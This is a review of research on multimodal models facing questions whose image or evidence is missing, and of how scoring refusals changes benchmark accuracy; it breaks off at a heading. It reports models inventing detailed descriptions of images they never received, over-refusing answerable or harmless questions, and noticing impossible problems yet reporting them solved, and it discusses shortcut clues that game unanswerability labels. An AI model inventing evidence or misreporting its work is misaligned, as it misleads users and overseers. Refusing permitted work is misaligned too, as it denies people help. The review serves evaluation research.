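# When multimodal models decline to answer for lack of information, and how scoring those refusals changes reported accuracy

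## What counts as a refusal for lack of information

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes video, as well as text. Developers compare these models by their accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Some of these questions reach the model without the information needed to answer them. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed the figures from questions in Japan's national licensing exams for the health professions and sent only the text. For some questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned an empty answer and a sentence in Japanese explaining that they could not answer because the attached figure was missing.

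Xun and colleagues score that refusal as a wrong answer. They argue that a licensing exam measures correct answers, and that a model that could drop hard questions from its score would look better than it is. But the figure was missing, as the model said. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, answered a question from the 2021 physicians' exam without its chart. The chart shows a mother's hormone levels during pregnancy and after birth, and the question asks which hormone the solid line A represents. Gemini chose hCG, a hormone that peaks early in pregnancy, and explained that line A matched hCG's usual pattern. The right answer is prolactin. Gemini's description of a line it never received scores zero, the same as the refusal that correctly reported a missing figure.

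### From image and question to a score

A multimodal model receives its input as a single sequence. An image encoder, a network trained to turn pictures into numbers, converts the image into a series of vectors. These join the vectors for the words, and the language model generates its reply from the whole sequence. Xun and colleagues send each question as a series of blocks: the question text, its figures, the answer options, any options that are themselves pictures, and finally the instructions. In their image-removed condition, they drop the image blocks and leave the rest unchanged, including references to a figure and the instruction to consult any images. The input has no marker for the missing image, so the model can detect the omission only from a reference to a figure that isn't there.

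To score replies, Xun and colleagues ask for a fixed format with one field for the answer and another for the reasoning. A program looks for an option label, accepts variants such as "3. Tryptophan" for option 3, and compares the label with the official key. It gives no partial credit, and a reply without a recognisable label counts as wrong.

A program of this kind has no separate mark for refusals. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second language model as a judge. The judge first classifies each reply as an answer, a hedged guess or a refusal, then checks the content of the answers and guesses.

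### Ways in which information can be lacking

The phone app VizWiz, released in 2011, was an early source of unanswerable questions. Blind people used it to photograph something and ask a spoken question about it. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) turned more than 31,000 of these questions into a dataset and collected ten answers to each from paid online workers. Blind users could not check whether a photograph contained the answer, and some photographs were blurred, badly framed or obscured by a finger over the lens. Most earlier datasets had assumed that the image contains the answer. For 28.63% of the VizWiz questions, at least half of the workers' answers were that the question could not be answered.

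Workers answering VizWiz questions could write "unsuitable image" when the photograph was too poor to use, or "unanswerable" when it did not contain the answer. In one case they answered "What type of pills are these?" with "unsuitable image", and in another they answered "When is the expiration date?" with "unanswerable". Systems trained on an older dataset scored about 0.07 out of 1 on the unanswerable questions. The same kinds of network trained on VizWiz, where "unanswerable" was one of the answers to learn, scored about 0.80.

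A question is unanswerable when the supplied image and text do not determine its answer. The most obvious case is a missing image. Evaluators remove images deliberately, but images also go missing by accident. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) points to failed uploads and forgotten attachments, after which a model may respond as if it had received the image.

More often, the model has an image, but it lacks the detail needed to answer the question. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three such cases in video. The detail may be out of frame or blocked from view, as when the question asks about the camera wearer's hair. It may be in view but too small or blurred to read, like the product name on a bucket. Or it may fall before or after the clip, as when the question asks what the wearer will do next with the dog.

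Information can be partly missing. *MathDoc* (2026) reports a test on noisy mathematics exam papers that covers up more and more of a question, in which some smaller models kept trying to answer until the covering reached 40%. Zhang and colleagues label questions "guessable" when visible clues narrow the answer without settling it. One of their clips shows a worker scraping a patch of floor beside finished flooring, and the model has to say what work follows. The clip doesn't show the next step, but the finished floor is a strong hint. Of their 1,721 questions, 429 are guessable, 661 answerable and 631 unanswerable. A benchmark with only two labels would reward a refusal on the flooring question and penalise a sensible guess.

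A question can also rest on a false premise, for example by asking the colour of a dog's collar when the picture contains no dog. The fault then lies in the question, even if the image is complete and sharp. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 900 questions from a benchmark called MoHoBench, of which 188 have false premises. The largest group, 305 questions, is subjective or philosophical. A better photograph would not settle those either, so the term "missing information" fits them only loosely.

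In multiple-choice tests, the correct option may also be missing. *Dr. No* (2026) describes a benchmark, MM-UPD, in which one set of questions fits the images but omits the right answer from the list. A model can interpret the image correctly and still have no correct option to choose. UNK-VQA, another benchmark that *Dr. No* uses, includes an "Unanswerable" option. A model declines by choosing that option, and it earns a mark when that choice is correct, as with any other answer.

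Finally, the accompanying text may be insufficient. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) lists five subsets of UNK-VQA, including one of questions whose text lacks details and one with objects hidden in the image. A question with missing words can still be answerable. Some VizWiz recordings began late and caught only a fragment, such as "oven set to thanks?", but Gurari and colleagues note that a listener can still infer the question.

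*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that models abstain when image or text evidence is absent, but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. A model's refusal rate on missing images is therefore a poor predictor of its refusal rate on blurred ones.

### What a model can return

Suresh and colleagues use a judge model to label each reply as an attempted answer, an evidence-based refusal, a safety refusal or a generic refusal. A separate flag marks mixed responses, which contain refusal language but also attempt an answer. Their models always receive an image, so the scheme doesn't need a label for replies that describe an image that wasn't sent. The table adds that case and technical failures. Its examples are invented replies to the hormone question, sent without its chart.

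| Response | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A choice, hedged or not | "Prolactin." |
| Evidence-based refusal | A refusal that gives missing or insufficient evidence as its reason | "The chart is missing, so I cannot identify line A." |
| Safety refusal | A refusal that treats the request as harmful or disallowed | "I cannot help with medical questions." |
| Generic refusal | A refusal with neither of these reasons | "I am unable to answer this." |
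| Mixed response | Refusal language together with an attempt | "I cannot see the chart, but it is probably prolactin." |
| Mirage answer | A description of an image the model never received, with no sign of doubt | "Line A surges after the birth, so it is prolactin." |
| Technical failure | No usable output | A timeout, or text in which no answer can be found |

Asadi and colleagues, who introduced the term "mirage", distinguish it from ordinary hallucination. A model that hallucinates adds unsupported details to a real task, such as an extra object in a picture it received. In a mirage, the picture itself is imaginary, and the rest of the response depends on it. A mirage answer can still be correct, as the one in the table is, so readers can't identify it from the score alone. If the model returns only "b", they also can't tell from the reply whether it guessed from the text or first described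 an imaginary chart.

Some safety refusals come from the provider's content filter rather than the model's own words. *GlobeBench* (2026), a text-only benchmark, counts a reply as a refusal when the filter ends it, even if part of the text has already come through. Among replies without a usable result, the benchmark recorded 3,696 refusals, all from four Claude models. An evaluator who searched only for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss replies that the filter cut off before any such phrase appeared.

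The line between a refusal and a technical failure is also a matter of convention. A "non-answer" is any response from which no answer can be scored, whether it is a refusal, an empty output or an output that a program cannot parse. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), another text-only study, counts a missing or null value as a rejection of the problem, but counts a call that ends without a reply as a failure. Xun and colleagues mark every non-answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues exclude invalid responses, which stay below 2.5% for every model and condition in the main evaluation, from that evaluation.

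### Why a refusal does not prove that the model noticed the gap

A model that refuses an unanswerable question has not necessarily recognized that information is missing. Some of the refusals that Suresh and colleagues collected do not show why the model declined. With no instruction added to the 900 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 312 times, and 92 of those refusals (29%) named neither a lack of evidence nor a safety concern. The same was true of 48 of InternVL3-2B's 125 refusals (38%).

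A model can also give the wrong reason for refusing. When Suresh and colleagues placed an instruction to refuse harmful requests after each question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 22 of the 900 questions for safety reasons, although all of them were harmless. Those 22 refusals would raise a plain refusal rate, but they don't show that the model noticed any missing evidence.

Evidence-based refusals are better evidence that a model recognized missing information, but a model can also learn to write "the image does not show this" as a habit. A model that wrote it every time would score perfectly on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions. Only answerable questions would reveal over-refusal, which means declining a question that the input does allow the model to answer. To support the claim that the model recognized what was missing, a refusal should name the particular thing, and the model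 should stop refusing when the evaluator supplies it.

An answer also does not prove that the model overlooked the missing information. According to the full title of *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, a model can notice that a problem is impossible "yet still report it as solved".

### Counting the responses

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, proposed that systems which answer questions about images should abstain rather than answer incorrectly. The standard task at the time required an answer to every question. The best systems reached over 70% accuracy on VQA v2, a standard set of questions about images, but when they used their own probabilities to decide when to abstain and were allowed an error rate of only 1%, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues added a second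 function that estimates how likely the system's answer is to be right and withholds it below a chosen threshold.

In VizWiz, questions are unanswerable because the photograph lacks the necessary information, so a person with good eyesight could not answer them either. Whitehead and colleagues instead have the system abstain when it is likely to be wrong, which may happen on a question that any person could answer at a glance. The two reasons for declining overlap, since some of the questions on which their systems abstained were ambiguous or unanswerable, but a low-confidence abstention is not necessarily a refusal for lack of information.

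Their measure of how much a system answers, coverage, applies in both cases. Let N be the number of questions, C the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and R the number of refusals. If every response falls into one of the last three groups, then

N = C + W + R

and coverage, the share of questions that the model answers, is

(C + W) / N.

The notation here has no letter for technical failures, so an evaluator has to count them in one of the groups or exclude them from N, and should report which.

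Suppose a model receives ten questions, answers four correctly and two wrongly, and refuses the other four. Its coverage is 60%. Dividing the correct answers by all ten questions gives an accuracy of 40%, while dividing them by the six answered questions gives 67%. A second model that answers all ten questions and gets five right scores 50% by either method, so it ranks above the first model only when refusals count in the denominator.

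Suppose one of the first model's four refusals was a mixed response: "I cannot see the chart, but it is probably prolactin." If the evaluator accepts the guess, C rises to five and R falls to three. Coverage becomes 70%, and the two accuracies become 50% and 71%. The first model now ties with the second under the rule where it had trailed.

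## Choosing questions that the input cannot answer

An evaluator who scores refusals has to know which questions the input can answer, because a refusal is correct only when the input lacks the answer. Wrong labels can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a test has 100 questions labelled unanswerable, but the input does answer ten of them. A model that answers those ten correctly and refuses the other 90 makes no mistakes but has a refusal rate of 90%, while a model that refuses all 100 scores 100%. Similarly, if a question labelled answerable is in fact unanswerable, a justified refusal counts as an over-refusal.

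### Removing an image that the question needs

The simplest way to make an unanswerable question is to remove the image from a question that has one, but the remaining text is often enough to answer it. Xun and colleagues tested six proprietary models on image questions from a physicians' exam, and the models averaged 87.5% with the images and 81.8% without them. The text of these questions typically gives enough clinical context to answer them. On the 36 image questions from the public health nurses' exam, almost all of them about charts or tables, the same models' average fell from 72.2% to 32.4% when the images were removed. Refusing to answer a physicians' question without its X-ray may therefore be an over-refusal, while refusing to answer a question about a missing chart is probably justified.

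Croteau and Heffernan made this judgement item by item in *Seeing Is Solving*. They took questions from Illustrative Mathematics, a middle-school curriculum, and kept the 541 that had exactly one picture in the question and one answer that a program could check. The first author gave each item one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | The figure holds information that the solution needs and the text lacks | 376 | Find the shaded area of a figure whose lengths appear only in the drawing |
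| Useful | The text is enough, and the figure makes it clearer | 122 | Find the surface area of a prism whose three dimensions are in the text |
| Not Required | The figure is decoration | 26 | Find the price of one neon bracelet at four for $1, beside a photograph of bracelets |
| Insufficient | Text and figure together do not give a unique answer | 17 | Find the distance between points B and D, neither of which is on the grid |

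The test used only the 376 Required items. The text of a Required item can still look complete. One item describes wire bent around an 8-by-10-inch rectangle to make a picture frame and asks for the frame's perimeter. In the figure, the wire runs around the rectangle in semicircular bumps, and the correct answer is 62.8 inches. From the text alone, the obvious answer is 36 inches, the perimeter of the rectangle.

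Croteau and Heffernan looked for the reverse error, in which an item is labeled Required even though its text is enough to answer it. Whenever a model got an item right without its figure, they reread the item. A correct answer alone didn't change the label, since the model might have guessed or remembered the curriculum, which anyone can read online. They downgraded an item to Useful only if the text stated every quantity and relation needed for a single solution, so that the solver didn't have to guess a value, choose between possible diagrams, or assume something like symmetry or an unstated scale.

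This check flagged 20 items, and six of them moved to Useful. In one, Andre starts with $15 and saves $5 a week, which gives y = 5x + 15 regardless of the accompanying graph of Noah's savings. The other 14 stayed Required. One of those was solvable only by assuming that the numbers 0.5 and 1 marked the two ends of the box in a box plot. Because the models refused at least 95% of the time without figures, the check could have missed items whose text was sufficient but which every model declined to answer.

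### How far two raters agree

Labels from one person need a second opinion. Another rater labelled 153 of the items without seeing the first author's labels or the models' answers, and the two agreed on 110 of them, or 72%. Two people who assigned labels at random would also agree some of the time, so Croteau and Heffernan report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

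Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each rater had assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

The calculation is easiest with two labels, Required and everything else. The first author labelled 70 of the 153 items Required and the second rater 72. By chance, both would choose Required for (70/153) × (72/153), or about 21.5% of the items, and both would choose the other label for (83/153) × (81/153), or about 28.7%. The expected agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.50. They agreed on 135 items, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.88 and kappa is 0.76. With all four labels, kappa is 0.59.

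Most of the disagreement behind the lower figure doesn't affect a test without images. The largest group, 17 of the 43 disagreements, was between Useful and Not Required, and the text is enough under either label. Of the 70 items that the first author had labelled Required, the second rater thought that only two were solvable from the text and that six others were Insufficient. Those six are unanswerable without the image whoever is right. If the second rater is right, they are also unanswerable with the image, and a model that has the image and refuses to answer loses a mark for a correct response.

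The 153 items were also harder than average to label, because Croteau and Heffernan included all 20 items that had been flagged because models answered them correctly. Agreement on the full set may be higher. However, most of the 376 Required items have had only one rater.

### Questions whose options are pictures

Some questions need much less judgement. In 223 of the 2,579 image questions that Xun and colleagues used, the answer options are themselves images. A question for pharmacists might offer five drawings of molecules, numbered 1 to 5. Once the evaluator removes the images, the model has only the question and five numbers, with no text connecting a number to a molecule. With one correct option out of five, a model given only the text should score about 20%.

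This makes the questions a useful control. A score well above chance without the images would suggest that the model has memorised the exam or that the answer key favours certain numbers. Xun and colleagues report that the models built for medicine scored at chance on these questions with the images, which suggests that those models can't use them. However, the sample is uneven, with 83 of the 223 questions coming from the pharmacists' exam and only one from the public health nurses'.

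### Changing the question or the image

An evaluator can also change something in the question or image that the answer depends on. In *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) did this to questions from VQA v2 in five ways. They replaced a noun in the question with a related one, such as "bridge" with "tunnel", or added or removed a negation, so that a question with one answer had countless possible answers. They blacked out the relevant object in the image or covered it with another part of the picture, such as the floor. They also swapped the whole picture for a similar one without the object. They left out yes/no questions because reversing the meaning of such a question often just reverses its answer.

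None of these changes guarantees an unanswerable question. A replacement noun may happen to fit something else in the picture, and the surroundings of a hidden object may reveal what it is. Guo and colleagues therefore had at least three paid workers judge each altered item and took the majority view. *From Knowing to Abstaining* reports that 5,045 of 11,036 altered items were still answerable, so assuming that every alteration worked would have mislabelled nearly half of the dataset. Even when the relevant object was blacked out, 311 of 807 items were still answerable.

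The unanswerable label also covers more than missing evidence. Workers had to give a reason for using it, and they most often chose that the question was unclear. The negated questions probably contribute to this. *From Knowing to Abstaining* lists them as questions with missing details, but Guo and colleagues changed the meaning of these questions without removing any details. A model that declines to answer one may be reacting to odd wording rather than a problem with the image.

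For *TUBench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) relied more on people to write the questions. The benchmark has 1,151 unanswerable questions, made in ten ways, and 1,203 answerable ones. Several of the ten ways use screenshots of short programs. One program compares a random number with 1 and prints "Hello" or "World" depending on the result. Nobody can tell from the screenshot whether the output is "Hello", but anyone can tell that it isn't "hello" with a small h. Both questions use the same image, so a model can't do well by refusing whenever it sees a random number.

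For photographs, the writers looked for things that were hidden, illegible, outside the frame, impossible to measure or not shown. In a picture of a ribbon-cutting, two of the five people wear black shoes and the others' shoes are out of sight, so we can't tell whether all five wear black shoes. For geometry problems, He and colleagues deleted one condition from the text and checked that the diagram didn't supply it. For tables, they covered a number needed for the answer. One table lists footballers' goals and misses, and the question is whether the left midfielder or the center midfielder took more shots. With the center midfielder's misses covered, that player's total can't be calculated.

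Three reviewers with doctorates checked the questions about code and photographs, and He and colleagues dropped any that a majority rejected. The standard was what an average person could tell from the image. Someone who had attended the ribbon-cutting might know about the shoes, but He and colleagues chose to ignore such cases. This is reasonable for people but riskier for models, which may have seen many photographs of the same places. For example, one question is whether a building that the photograph cuts off has fewer than five floors. A model that recognised the street and knew the building could give the correct answer and lose a mark for it.

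### Changing the options

Changing the options or the image can also make a multiple-choice question unanswerable. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses both methods in the three tasks of MM-UPD, which it builds from MMBench, a general benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images. For a question about the colour of a red bus, the first task would delete "red" and leave the other colours (820 questions). The second would replace all the options with those of an unrelated question, such as a list of cities (919 questions). The third would keep the question and options but show a different picture, such as a bowl of soup (356 questions).

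Before making any changes, Miyai and colleagues removed the questions that GPT-4 could answer without the image. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted a question as answerable only if GPT-4 chose correctly each time the options were reordered. They then cleaned each task by hand. After deleting the right option, they looked for questions on which another option might pass as correct. After shuffling the option sets, they looked for sets that fitted by accident. For the third task, they excluded questions that suit almost any picture, such as which caption is correct.

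Only the third task removes visual evidence. In the first, the bus is visible, and Miyai and colleagues accept the reply "red" as well as "none of the above" and "I cannot answer". In the second, a reader can tell without looking at the photograph that a list of cities doesn't answer a question about colour. A single refusal rate for MM-UPD would therefore mix three different abilities, and a high rate would not show that a model notices when an image lacks the answer.

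### Questions that no image could settle

A better photograph would make most of TUBench's questions answerable, but not the subjective or philosophical ones in MoHoBench. An example of the latter might be a photograph of an old man on a bench, paired with the question "Has he lived a good life?"

In *VisionTrap*, Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) use pictures of things that don't exist. They collected 300 images and wrote five questions for each, with four answer options per question, none of which is meant to be right. Some images are surreal scenes with impossible objects. Others fuse animals with objects, such as a mechanical horse, with a question about what it consumes to keep its machinery running. The rest show figures from fiction and myth, such as Zeus, with a question about how he generates electricity. A second annotator checked whether each image allowed a reasonable answer.

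These labels are easier to dispute than the label on a question about a missing chart. Someone who says that the mechanical horse runs on oil is accepting the picture's fiction, and someone who knows Greek myth could reply that the Cyclopes made Zeus's thunderbolts. Neither person has invented evidence the way a model does when it describes a chart it never received. An evaluator who pools such questions with missing-image questions will count some harmless make-believe as failure to notice missing information.

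All 1,500 questions in VisionTrap are unanswerable, so Saadat and colleagues used 1,000 answerable questions from VQA v2 to test for over-refusal. LLaVA 7B, a small open model, had the best result of the four models tested on the unanswerable questions, declining 96.7% of them, but it also declined 97.2% of the answerable ones.

Even this comparison has a weakness, because the surreal scenes and fused animals came from image generators, whereas VQA v2 consists of real photographs. A model that learned to refuse artificial-looking pictures would do very well on both sets without considering any of the questions.

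### Clues that give the label away

A shortcut is a clue that lets a model judge, without comparing the question with the image, whether the question is answerable. TUBench's tables contain one, because the answerable version of a question comes with a complete table and the unanswerable version with a table that has a blanked cell.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* measures such clues with a probe, a small classifier that reads another model's internal state. The experiment gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B either the image alone or the question and options alone, and recorded the model's internal state just before it would have started to reply. The probe learned to predict from that state whether the question was answerable, and was tested on questions held out from training. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B received only the images, the probe correctly labelled 99.67% of TUBench's table questions.

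The table gives the probe's accuracy on several question sets. The last column is the score for always choosing the more common label, so only results well above it suggest a clue. VAD-R, in the bottom row, is the benchmark that *From Knowing to Abstaining* introduces.

| Questions | Text only | Image only | More common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUBench, tables with a covered number | 50.0% | 99.7% | 50.0% |
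| TUBench, geometry with a deleted condition | 77.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| TUBench, photographs | 77.9% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD, correct option deleted | 99.8% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| MM-UPD, unrelated options | 98.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD, unrelated image | 50.0% | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| UNK-VQA, all changes | 54.0% | 52.6% | 53–54% |
| VAD-R | 48.2% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The change that makes a question unanswerable usually leaves a clue, in the image if the evaluator covered a number or in the text if they deleted a condition. A high score from a text-only probe is not a fault when the options are unrelated to the question, because that mismatch is entirely in the text. A high score is more troubling when the evaluator has deleted the correct option. Detecting that "red" is missing from a list of colours should require the image of the bus, yet the probe was almost always right without it, so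 it must have picked up something about the form of the list.

A model that refused to answer whenever a table had a blank cell would refuse every unanswerable question about TUBench's tables and none of the answerable ones, and it could decide when to refuse without reading the questions. Outside the benchmark, it would refuse even when the blank cell didn't matter to the question.

The probe shows that the clue exists, but not that ordinary models use it, and He and colleagues have evidence that some did not. In the tables for 168 answerable questions, they covered a number that had nothing to do with the answer. The proprietary models they tested did about as well on these as on the intact tables, and much worse on the truly unanswerable ones, so those models were not simply refusing whenever a cell was covered. A model trained on such questions is more likely to rely on the clue, since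 the probe also had labelled examples to learn from. The control suggests a simple remedy of covering an irrelevant number in every answerable table as well.

Even without a hidden clue, a question can be too easy to recognise as unanswerable because of the picture paired with it. He et al. took 50 unanswerable questions about photographs and changed only the pictures. GPT-4o recognised 60% of the questions as unanswerable with the original photographs, 88% with hand-picked similar photographs that lacked some of the objects mentioned in the question, and 98% with random photographs. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rates were 72%, 88% and 98%.

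### Checking for clues before the test

VAD-R avoids traces of editing by using unaltered natural photographs, but this isn't sufficient by itself. VizWiz also uses natural photographs, yet Guo and colleagues point out that many of its unanswerable questions are easy to spot because they have little connection with the picture. A question's wording can also reveal that it is unanswerable.

For this reason, the questions in VAD-R were filtered as well. A language model wrote the candidates, and 30,386 of them passed a first quality check. A text-only probe then tried to predict which were answerable, and only the 8,357 hardest to predict were kept. Mislabelled questions are also hard to predict, so a filter like this tends to keep them. A second model therefore compared the 4,066 remaining unanswerable questions with their photographs and confirmed only 926 as unanswerable. Adding an equal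 number of answerable questions brought the total to 1,852.

The near-chance scores for VAD-R in the table are partly due to this design. The filter and the later test both use the internal state of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the filter had already removed the sort of clue that the test could detect. The probe was also trained on only 300 questions, compared with more than 2,000 for TUBench and more than 15,000 for MM-UPD. A different probe trained on more data might still score above chance.

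A human expert also checked 100 of the test questions and found 93 annotations correct, six wrong and one borderline. If all six errors are in the answerability labels, a model that judged all 100 questions correctly would still lose six points. A gap of a few points between two strong models on VAD-R may therefore be due to label errors alone.

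## How often models refuse, guess or describe an image they were never given

Published refusal rates for missing images range from under 10% to almost 100%. When Croteau and Heffernan removed the figures from mathematics questions, six models refused in 95.4% to 98.9% of runs. In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues reported that newer models, when asked about images they had not been given, described them in more than 60% of cases on average. With one common instruction added, most of those models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

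### Mathematics questions without their figures

Croteau and Heffernan ran each of their 376 Required questions three times without its figure, for 1,128 runs per model. They also did 1,128 runs per model with the figure included, and the last column of the table shows in how many of those runs the model refused to answer.

| Model | Version date | Refused | Wrong | Correct | Refused with the figure |
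|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1,092 | 26 | 10 | 150 |
| Grok 2 Vision | December 2024 | 1,076 | 34 | 18 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,102 | 10 | 16 | 176 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1,101 | 10 | 17 | 215 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 1,084 | 14 | 30 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1,115 | 3 | 10 | 357 |

Models answered in only 198 of the 6,768 runs without figures, and 101 of those answers were correct. All 101 came from the 14 questions that Croteau and Heffernan had reread and kept as Required, where a natural assumption happened to be true.

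With the figures, the refusal rate fell to between 7% and 32%. The prompt was the same in both conditions, so the models weren't simply refusing everything. Grok 4 refused most often in both conditions, and its 357 refusals with the figures probably include many over-refusals.

However, the prompt invited refusals by instructing the model to set an "isSolvable" field in its structured reply to false and list what was missing if it lacked the information to solve the problem. Croteau and Heffernan counted a reply as a refusal only when the field was false. For the wire picture frame problem, Grok 4 set the field to false in one run and asked for the figure or a description of the wire's path, while o3 set it to true and answered 36 inches.

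### Questions about images that don't exist

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that are never provided. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, covering medicine, biology, everyday scenes, science, technical drawings, geography, art and reading text. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models tested included GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They received each question through the developers' APIs with no other instructions, except that Asadi and colleagues added "Answer based on the image." to questions that could also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon.

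The invented details are often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked which celestial object the image showed, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars, Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon and GPT-4.1 Saturn.

The mirage rate is the share of replies that, as judged by GPT-5, neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. It might wrongly include safety refusals that don't mention the image and one-word answers that describe nothing, and it misses replies that invent an image but hedge. The remaining replies are a mixture of refusals and hedged guesses, so a mirage rate of 60% does not mean a refusal rate of 40%.

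Judge models can also inflate the rate. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared two judges with human raters on a different set of replies, and both judges overestimated the overall mirage rate. A similar error could shift the Phantom-0 figures somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them and the mathematics results.

Asadi and colleagues then repeated the test with an instruction that evaluators often use, which included the words "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." This raised the mirage rate for all but one of the models with extended thinking, even though the instruction could have drawn attention to the lack of visual evidence. Starting the prompt with "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply.

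Models detected the missing image more often in the companies' chat apps than through the API, but this difference disappeared when the prompt included a false claim that an image was attached.

### What could explain the gap

The most obvious difference is the prompt. The mathematics study's prompt mentioned that information might be missing and included a field for reporting it, whereas Phantom-0's did neither. But neither group tested its questions with both kinds of prompt, so we don't know how many of the mathematics refusals depended on the field.

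*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, June 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It reports results for 14 models, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. Each question came in four versions: with the right image, an unrelated image of the same kind, an unrelated image of a different kind, and a black image. The paper's mirage rate is the number of answers to the three invalid versions divided by the number of all questions, including those with the right image, so it cannot exceed 75%. Under a basic prompt, the models' rates were between 57.3% and 75.0%. Dividing by 0.75 shows that every model answered at least 76% of the questions with a black or unrelated image, and some answered all of them.

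Miah and colleagues also prompted models to label the image as well as answer the question. The more capable models then corrected some of their errors, while the weaker ones still labelled most images as related to the question. A field like "isSolvable" could plausibly have a similar effect, although the models in the mathematics study, unlike these, were given no image.

Multiple-choice options can't explain the gap, because Phantom-0 has open questions and Croteau and Heffernan scored a final answer such as a number or an expression. GPT-5 also refused some of the multiple-choice questions in the Japanese exams, so options don't rule out refusals. The accompanying instructions may matter more. When Asadi and colleagues ran multiple-choice benchmarks without images, they instructed the model in most prompts that it "MUST select exactly one answer", so a refusal would have broken the instructions.

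Neither group of evaluators told the models that the image was missing, so that cannot explain the gap either. But their questions were worded differently. Phantom-0's questions refer to an image as if it were present, with phrases like "this chest X-ray". Croteau and Heffernan anonymised the image tags in the web code of their questions, and any tag left in the text would have shown where a figure belonged. They did not analyse which words in a question made a refusal more likely.

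Subject matter is still a plausible explanation for the difference between the two sets of results. A model can name a plausible bird or tissue without specific facts, but to calculate a shaded area it must first invent the measurements. Mathematics is not among Phantom-0's listed domains, so the two sets of results have no subject in common. Asadi and colleagues did find that mirage rates differ between domains.

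The studies also tested different models. Asadi and colleagues observed that the newest version of a model can have a higher mirage rate than older versions, which would fit the high refusal rates of the older models in the mathematics study. GPT-4.1 slightly complicates this explanation, because it refused 98% of the mathematics runs but also described Saturn's rings when it had been given no image. One reply can't establish a rate, but it shows that a model can refuse in one setting and invent an image in the other.

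The prompt is the best supported of these explanations, because the rates changed when the prompt did, while the questions and models stayed the same. Separating its effect from those of subject matter and model version would require testing the same models on both sets of questions, with and without the solvability field.

### Images and documents with something missing

Evaluators more often give models a damaged image than no image at all. *Knowing When Not to Answer* introduces MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 questions, of which 942 are unanswerable. It has 553 questions from university-level exams in science, engineering and medicine, and 1,526 about long documents. The developers made questions unanswerable by masking or blurring images, hiding pages, changing numbers, adding contradictory captions or rewriting the question.

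The standard prompt asked the model to answer carefully and did not mention refusing. Under that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 1.2% of the unanswerable exam questions, or three out of 253. GPT-5 refused 4.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B 4.0%. On the documents, Sonnet 4.5 refused 17.0% of the time, but the other two refused less than 4% of the time.

These rates are more surprising given how the developers checked the questions. They accepted an altered question automatically only if two models judged it unanswerable, and sent it to a person if the two disagreed. The checkers came from the same families as the models in the test, so models of the same kind could often recognise an unanswerable question when asked about it directly, but answered anyway when they received the question alone. This fits the idea that the solvability field raised refusals in the mathematics study. A stern warning against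 mistakes also raised Sonnet 4.5's rate on the exam questions from 1.2% to 41.7%.

The refusal rate depends partly on what counts as a refusal. In another run, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and any answer rated 3 or lower counted as a refusal. By this measure, GPT-5 refused 39.0% of the unanswerable exam questions. The developers chose the threshold because it gave the best results on the same test, so it might work less well on new questions.

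The type of damage mattered as well. For this comparison the developers used Sonnet 4.5 with the warning and step-by-step reasoning.

| Questions | What the developers changed | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | Cropped or masked the image | 80 | 26.2% |
| Exams | Blurred, darkened or obstructed the image | 60 | 43.3% |
| Exams | Made the question ambiguous or contradictory | 48 | 45.8% |
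| Exams | Asked for something the image cannot show | 65 | 78.5% |
| Documents | Added a contradictory caption | 85 | 37.6% |
| Documents | Moved the question outside the document's scope | 54 | 64.8% |
| Documents | Corrupted numbers or tables | 196 | 71.4% |
| Documents | Hid or blurred the evidence | 354 | 86.4% |

The paper concludes that models refuse more often when evidence is absent than when it is degraded or contradictory. The document results support this, but the exam results fit it less well. Black rectangles over most of a picture produced the fewest refusals, and heavy blur produced more. The categories also overlap, since a blurred chart counts as removed evidence in a document but as obscured evidence in an exam question.

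A better explanation, which the paper also gives, is that Sonnet 4.5 refuses when information is obviously missing. A hidden page or an impossible request is easy to notice, but a model can still reason from a partly masked picture. None of these categories removes the image entirely, so the table can't resolve the disagreement over absent images.

### Adding a second model to check the answer

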